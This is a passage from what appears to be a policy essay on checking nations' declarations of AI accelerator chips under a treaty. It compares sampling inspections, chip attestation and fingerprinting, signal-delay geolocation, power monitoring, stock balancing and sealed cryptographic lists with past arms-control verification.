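Inspectors also have to spread their sample over the whole site. One percent of the chips fills 14 racks. If the operator had emptied 14 racks and the inspectors saved time by reading every chip in five random racks, they would check up to 360 chips but have only a 5 percent chance of opening an empty rack. No sample from a declared site can rule out chips at sites the state left off its list.

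A number on a label is also weak evidence, as the replicas alleged in the Super Micro case suggest. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check that the machines run and to look for signs of tampering with the stickers.

They also propose sending an owner a few randomly chosen serial numbers and requiring the owner to ship those chips within 24 to 48 hours to a nearby American embassy or consulate, where staff would examine them. Treaty parties could do the same through each other's embassies. This saves inspectors a trip, but the samples must be small because owners can't pull hundreds of working chips at a time. If 1 percent of the chips were missing, a request for 20 would have only an 18 percent chance of including a missing chip. A chip's arrival also shows only that it was probably in the country, since the owner could have fetched it from another site.

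Live video is cheaper than a visit, but an operator could send the auditor synthetic footage. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the auditor give unpredictable instructions during the call, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

### Having a chip prove its identity

Advanced accelerators hold a secret cryptographic key. An inspector can send the chip a random number, have the chip sign it with the key, and check the signature against the manufacturer's records. A copied sticker would not pass this test. Avellar and Grunewald would screen chips by serial number first, then use the signature for confirmation.

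The signature proves only that something with the key responded. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design this feature to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, and that a well-equipped laboratory might extract the key. A government with thousands of chips would have the resources to try. Trust between rivals is also a problem, because American inspectors would be relying on Huawei's keys and Chinese inspectors on Nvidia's.

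Tee and Happel therefore propose identifying a chip by tiny physical differences left by manufacturing. Their program makes different parts of the chip race to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they do so depends on those differences. The inspector supplies a random number that changes the race each time, so the operator can't replay an old answer. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

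If 1.2 percent of genuine chips failed the test, a sample of 300 would produce three or four false alarms, about as many as the real gaps inspectors would expect to find if 1 percent of the chips were missing. Running the test a second time would help, but 24 chips are too few to show that the method would work on 100,800. The inspectors would also need a record of each chip from before the sale. For chips already in use, they could make a record on their first visit, but it would reveal only later swaps.

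Timing tests can also check the declared chip model. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured how long each part of a chip took to reach different regions of its memory. In Nvidia's B200, requests that crossed between its two pieces of silicon took about 30 clock cycles longer. The older V100 showed no such split, so an operator could not easily pass off V100s as B200s.

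### Estimating location from signal delay

A server at a known place can send a chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200,000 kilometers a second, and the message has to go there and back, so the chip's distance $d$ from the server can be no more than

$$d \le \tfrac{1}{2} \times 200{,}000 \text{ km/s} \times \text{response time}$$

A reply within 0.79 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 79 kilometers away. Using 169 measurement points around the world, Alpay and Alpay placed a rented B200 within 44 kilometers of the data center where its provider said it was, and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. The result depends on having servers nearby. A sparser set of measurements for another machine, supposedly in Sofia, could not rule out Reykjavik.

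A quick reply shows that a chip is near the server, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away, because the host can add delay. The method can therefore support a declared location but can't prove that a country has no chips elsewhere. An error of 44 kilometers is also too large to distinguish between two data centers outside the same city. Spares in a warehouse, chips in transit and machines cut off from the internet do not reply at all.

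An operator could also move the real chip and leave behind a decoy that answers with the real chip's stolen key. Tee and Happel's test might expose the decoy. But each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an operator who found a way to finish 1 percent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of about 2,900 kilometers.

Still, the method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under \$1 million to develop the software and \$2.5 million to \$12.5 million a year for the servers. It could also keep a chip's exact location secret. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip with a secure processor that would measure its distance from known servers and report only that it was inside an allowed area.

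### Comparing power use

A power meter at Alder Flats would not reveal that 1 percent of the chips were missing, because ordinary changes in workload move the reading by much more. It could reveal a large error in the declaration, for example if the site drew twice the power its listed chips could use. Power readings are even weaker evidence of what the chips are doing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) conclude in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power measurements alone limit hidden computation only weakly.

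Power monitoring is more useful for finding sites that nobody has listed. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, about as much as 20 American homes. If a cluster that size had its own meter, it would stand out from shops and offices, which use much less power at night.

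Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering parts of its network with the total on its customers' meters. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

A cluster behind the meter of a large factory is much harder to find. Parshall concludes that grid data can't detect it directly, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts. In many of the scenarios, they would make on the order of 30,000 visits a year in the United States, about as many as American workplace safety inspectors make. The CFE parties together made just over 2,500 inspections in the treaty's first three years.

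The method is also better suited to catching private groups than governments. A government hiding its own cluster could alter the meter data before handing it over. It could also generate the power on site, a possibility that Parshall sets aside.

### Balancing stock against production

BC Hydro's comparison has an equivalent for chips. Suppose a state's last list showed 1,000,000 accelerators. Since then it has received 400,000, transferred 50,000 to other countries and scrapped 30,000 under supervision. Its new list should show

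$$1{,}000{,}000 + 400{,}000 - 50{,}000 - 30{,}000 = 1{,}320{,}000$$

If the state declares 1,290,000, it has 30,000 chips to explain, or 2.3 percent of the expected stock.

Nuclear inspectors do the same sum for uranium and plutonium, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". At plants that handle powders and liquids, the difference is rarely zero even when everyone is honest, because scales are imperfect and some material sticks to the equipment. Inspectors therefore check whether it is larger than measurement error could explain. For countable items, such as sealed fuel rods, the difference should be zero, and any other figure needs an explanation.

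Chips are countable items, so the stricter standard should apply, but a gap of 30,000 doesn't necessarily mean diversion. If the 400,000 chips arrived over three months, deliveries averaged 4,400 a day, so a week of shipments that sellers had recorded but buyers had not would account for the whole gap. Unreported breakdowns probably would not explain it, because at the replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a stock of this size would lose only about 1,300 chips in three months.

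The calculation has to be done separately for each model, or a state could replace 30,000 new chips with 30,000 old ones without changing the total. A surplus needs explaining as much as a shortfall, because it may mean that chips were smuggled in.

The balance depends on accurate records of what arrived. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a registry in which chip factories would report how much they produced and where it went, subject to surprise audits. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could track new chips because the supply chain is concentrated, with a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominating the advanced packaging that frontier chips need. For Nvidia chips in China, the United States could compare the seller's records with the buyer's. For Huawei's chips, both sets of records would be Chinese, and there would be no independent check unless inspectors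 could also visit the factories.

The opening stock is a bigger weakness. If a state left 100,000 chips off its first list and never mentioned them again, every later balance could still come out right. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if all new chips were tracked, inspectors would have to search only for chips that existed before the agreement. As those chips aged and the declared stock grew, they would make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power.

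### Committing to a list without showing it

Under the National Academies' method, a state hands over a digital fingerprint of each record and reveals the record later. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018) extended the idea to a whole country. They had in mind North Korea, which might refuse to give the United States a complete list of its nuclear sites because the list would show where to bomb.

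In their scheme, the state combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one is left. For four sites with fingerprints $h_1$ to $h_4$, and a public fingerprinting procedure $H$, the top fingerprint is

$$T = H\big(H(h_1, h_2),\ H(h_3, h_4)\big)$$

At first the state publishes only $T$. To open site 4, it hands over that site's record, along with $h_3$ and $H(h_1, h_2)$. Anyone can then compute $h_4$ from the record, combine it with the other two hashes, and check whether the result is $T$. They learn nothing about what is at the other three sites. If the state had altered the record after publishing $T$, the result would not match.

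Philippe and colleagues would also divide the map into squares, one minute of latitude by one of longitude, and give every square an entry, including empty ones. North Korea would have 151,200 squares and an estimated 100 to 200 sites. Each entry would include a random number, so that outsiders couldn't recognize the empty squares by their fingerprints, and a second random number from an outside party, to show that the state made the entry recently. An entry could have two layers, one for the type of site and one for the quantities there. The state could keep the quantities sealed until just before an inspection.

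Including empty squares helps the other side check that the declaration is complete. Suppose a satellite photographs unfamiliar cooling towers beside a warehouse. The other side names the coordinates, and the state has to reveal its entry for that square. If the entry lists the data center, the state declared it before anyone asked, and inspectors can visit it later under the normal procedure. If the entry is "nothing here", the state is on record with a false statement, much as it would have been after falsely writing "NONE" in the INF Memorandum. Philippe and colleagues would then require a special inspection.

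The same scheme would be practical for a much larger country. A rectangle around the 48 contiguous American states contains about 5.2 million squares, and opening one would require only 23 fingerprints besides the record. A square in a city might contain dozens of small clusters, so its entry would have to be a list.

The openness that shows a state is complying may also make it less secure, a general problem that Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. Sealed entries would do little to hide the largest commercial data centers, since companies announce these sites and satellites can see them. The details are more sensitive. A competitor could use a list of models and quantities to work out what a company had bought and how much capacity it would soon have. An enemy would want to know which ordinary-looking building held the intelligence agency's chips.

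Sealing the list only delays these disclosures, because every inspection opens an entry. The delay is more useful for chips than for missile silos. A silo stays in place for decades, but newer chips will have largely overtaken the accelerators on a two-year-old list.

Secrecy also has a drawback for the side receiving the list, which can't add up sealed entries, compare them with sales records or search them for odd patterns. The best compromise is probably to publish national totals by model, list large commercial sites openly and seal the entries for military sites.

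Cryptography might eventually reduce this burden. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a sealed record that follows each warhead through its life. Every change comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys the treaty's rules, and the proof doesn't reveal what changed. A similar proof could in principle show that sealed chip entries add up to the declared total.

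A sealed list can still be false. If a state seals an entry for 100,800 chips but has only 90,000, the fingerprints will match, and inspectors will discover the error only by checking the chips.

### Sorting the mismatches

Most of the disputes over treaty lists fall into five groups, and each suggests a different remedy:

| Mismatch | Example in a chip list | Treaty precedent | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
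| Clerical error | A clerk leaves out a row of racks | The first INF list put seven missiles too many at Pueblo | A correction period after each list |
| Timing | Chips ship before the list's date and arrive after it | Hundreds of tanks had reached Buy since the last list | A notification giving the dates |
| Definition | A state doesn't count broken chips | The Soviet Union left out tanks it had moved to the navy | A ruling by the consultative commission |
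| Refused access | An operator keeps inspectors out of one hall | Covers on the SS-25 hid its warheads, and in 2022 Russia refused inspections altogether | A demonstration, or suspension if the refusal continues |
| Undeclared stock | A working data center is on no list | The tank store at Urechye was missing from the 1990 data | A challenge inspection |

Real gaps often have several causes. Suppose notifications show that 17,000 of the 30,000 missing accelerators were still in transit on the list's date. The state then finds that it omitted 60 racks of 72 chips each, or 4,320 chips, and corrects its list. Another 6,000 are broken chips that it thought it no longer had to report. The state says the remaining 2,680 are in a military hall that inspectors may not enter. The gap has shrunk by more than 90 percent, but even if the remaining chips were only H100s, they would be enough for 167 clusters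 at the draft treaty's threshold.

It makes sense to start with the least demanding remedies because they clear up innocent mismatches first. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar sequence for ambiguous findings. The inspecting side would first ask for clarification and then investigate a specific point. If doubts remained, it could demand more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the cluster or, finally, a partial penalty.

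The correction period should be short. If states exchanged chip lists every quarter, the CFE Treaty's 90-day correction period would last until the next list was due. Thirty days would be enough if the state had to explain each change.

The commission may be unable to settle a dispute over definitions, because under a consensus rule the party that left something out can block the ruling. It would help to count disputed chips by default until the commission decides otherwise, since the owner would then have a reason to settle the question quickly. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already treats broken chips this way.

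For the military hall, the parties could try a demonstration like the one Russia held for the SS-25's cover. The host might switch off the machines, hide everything except the serial numbers and let inspectors read a random sample. That would confirm the count without revealing how the chips were used.

Challenge inspections are the natural response to undeclared stock, but governments may hesitate to use them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No state has used this power. One likely reason is that the request is an accusation, and a government that finds nothing looks foolish. Challenges might become more routine if states had a fixed number each year and expected one another to use them.

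Suspending the exchange by withholding one's own list is the weakest remedy. The United States did this in 2023, and Russia did not return to the exchange. With chips, exporting countries could also stop deliveries until the state admitted inspectors. That would put pressure on a country that imports its accelerators, but much less on one that makes its own.

### Where chips differ from missiles and tanks

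The arms control methods relied on the size of the weapons. CFE inspectors could skip any room with doors too narrow for a tank. An accelerator fits through any door, so an inspector looking for hidden chips could not rule out a room by the width of its doors. A challenge inspection of a large office building might take days and still miss chips hidden in a cupboard.

An accelerator declaration would also cover far more items. Russia's last New START list had 540 deployed missiles and bombers, and a single unexplained missile would have been serious. With 1,290,000 accelerators, an error rate of 0.1 percent means 1,290 chips in the wrong column. A treaty would need a tolerance for such errors, and a state could then hide chips within it. Setting a separate tolerance for each site and each model would at least keep a state from using the whole tolerance in one place.

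When accelerators are privately owned, a company might deceive its own government, which would then sign a false declaration in good faith. Moscow offered a similar excuse for the SS-23s. Baker and colleagues propose judging governments partly by who reports the problem. A government is well placed to discover violations on its own territory, so if it reports one promptly, it is probably not involved. If foreign inspectors find the violation first, that counts against the government. Governments would also need legal authority to let foreign inspectors into private buildings, which armies never needed for their own bases.

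Finally, accelerators go out of date much faster than weapons. Russia and the United States argued for years over how to eliminate the Peacekeeper, and the missile was just as relevant at the end. A dispute that long over 30,000 accelerators would outlast the chips' useful life. If the computing power sold each quarter keeps doubling every nine months, even a two-year delay would let a state get most of the benefit of its hidden chips. The consultative commission would therefore have to settle disputes within weeks, with the disputed chips switched off in the meantime.
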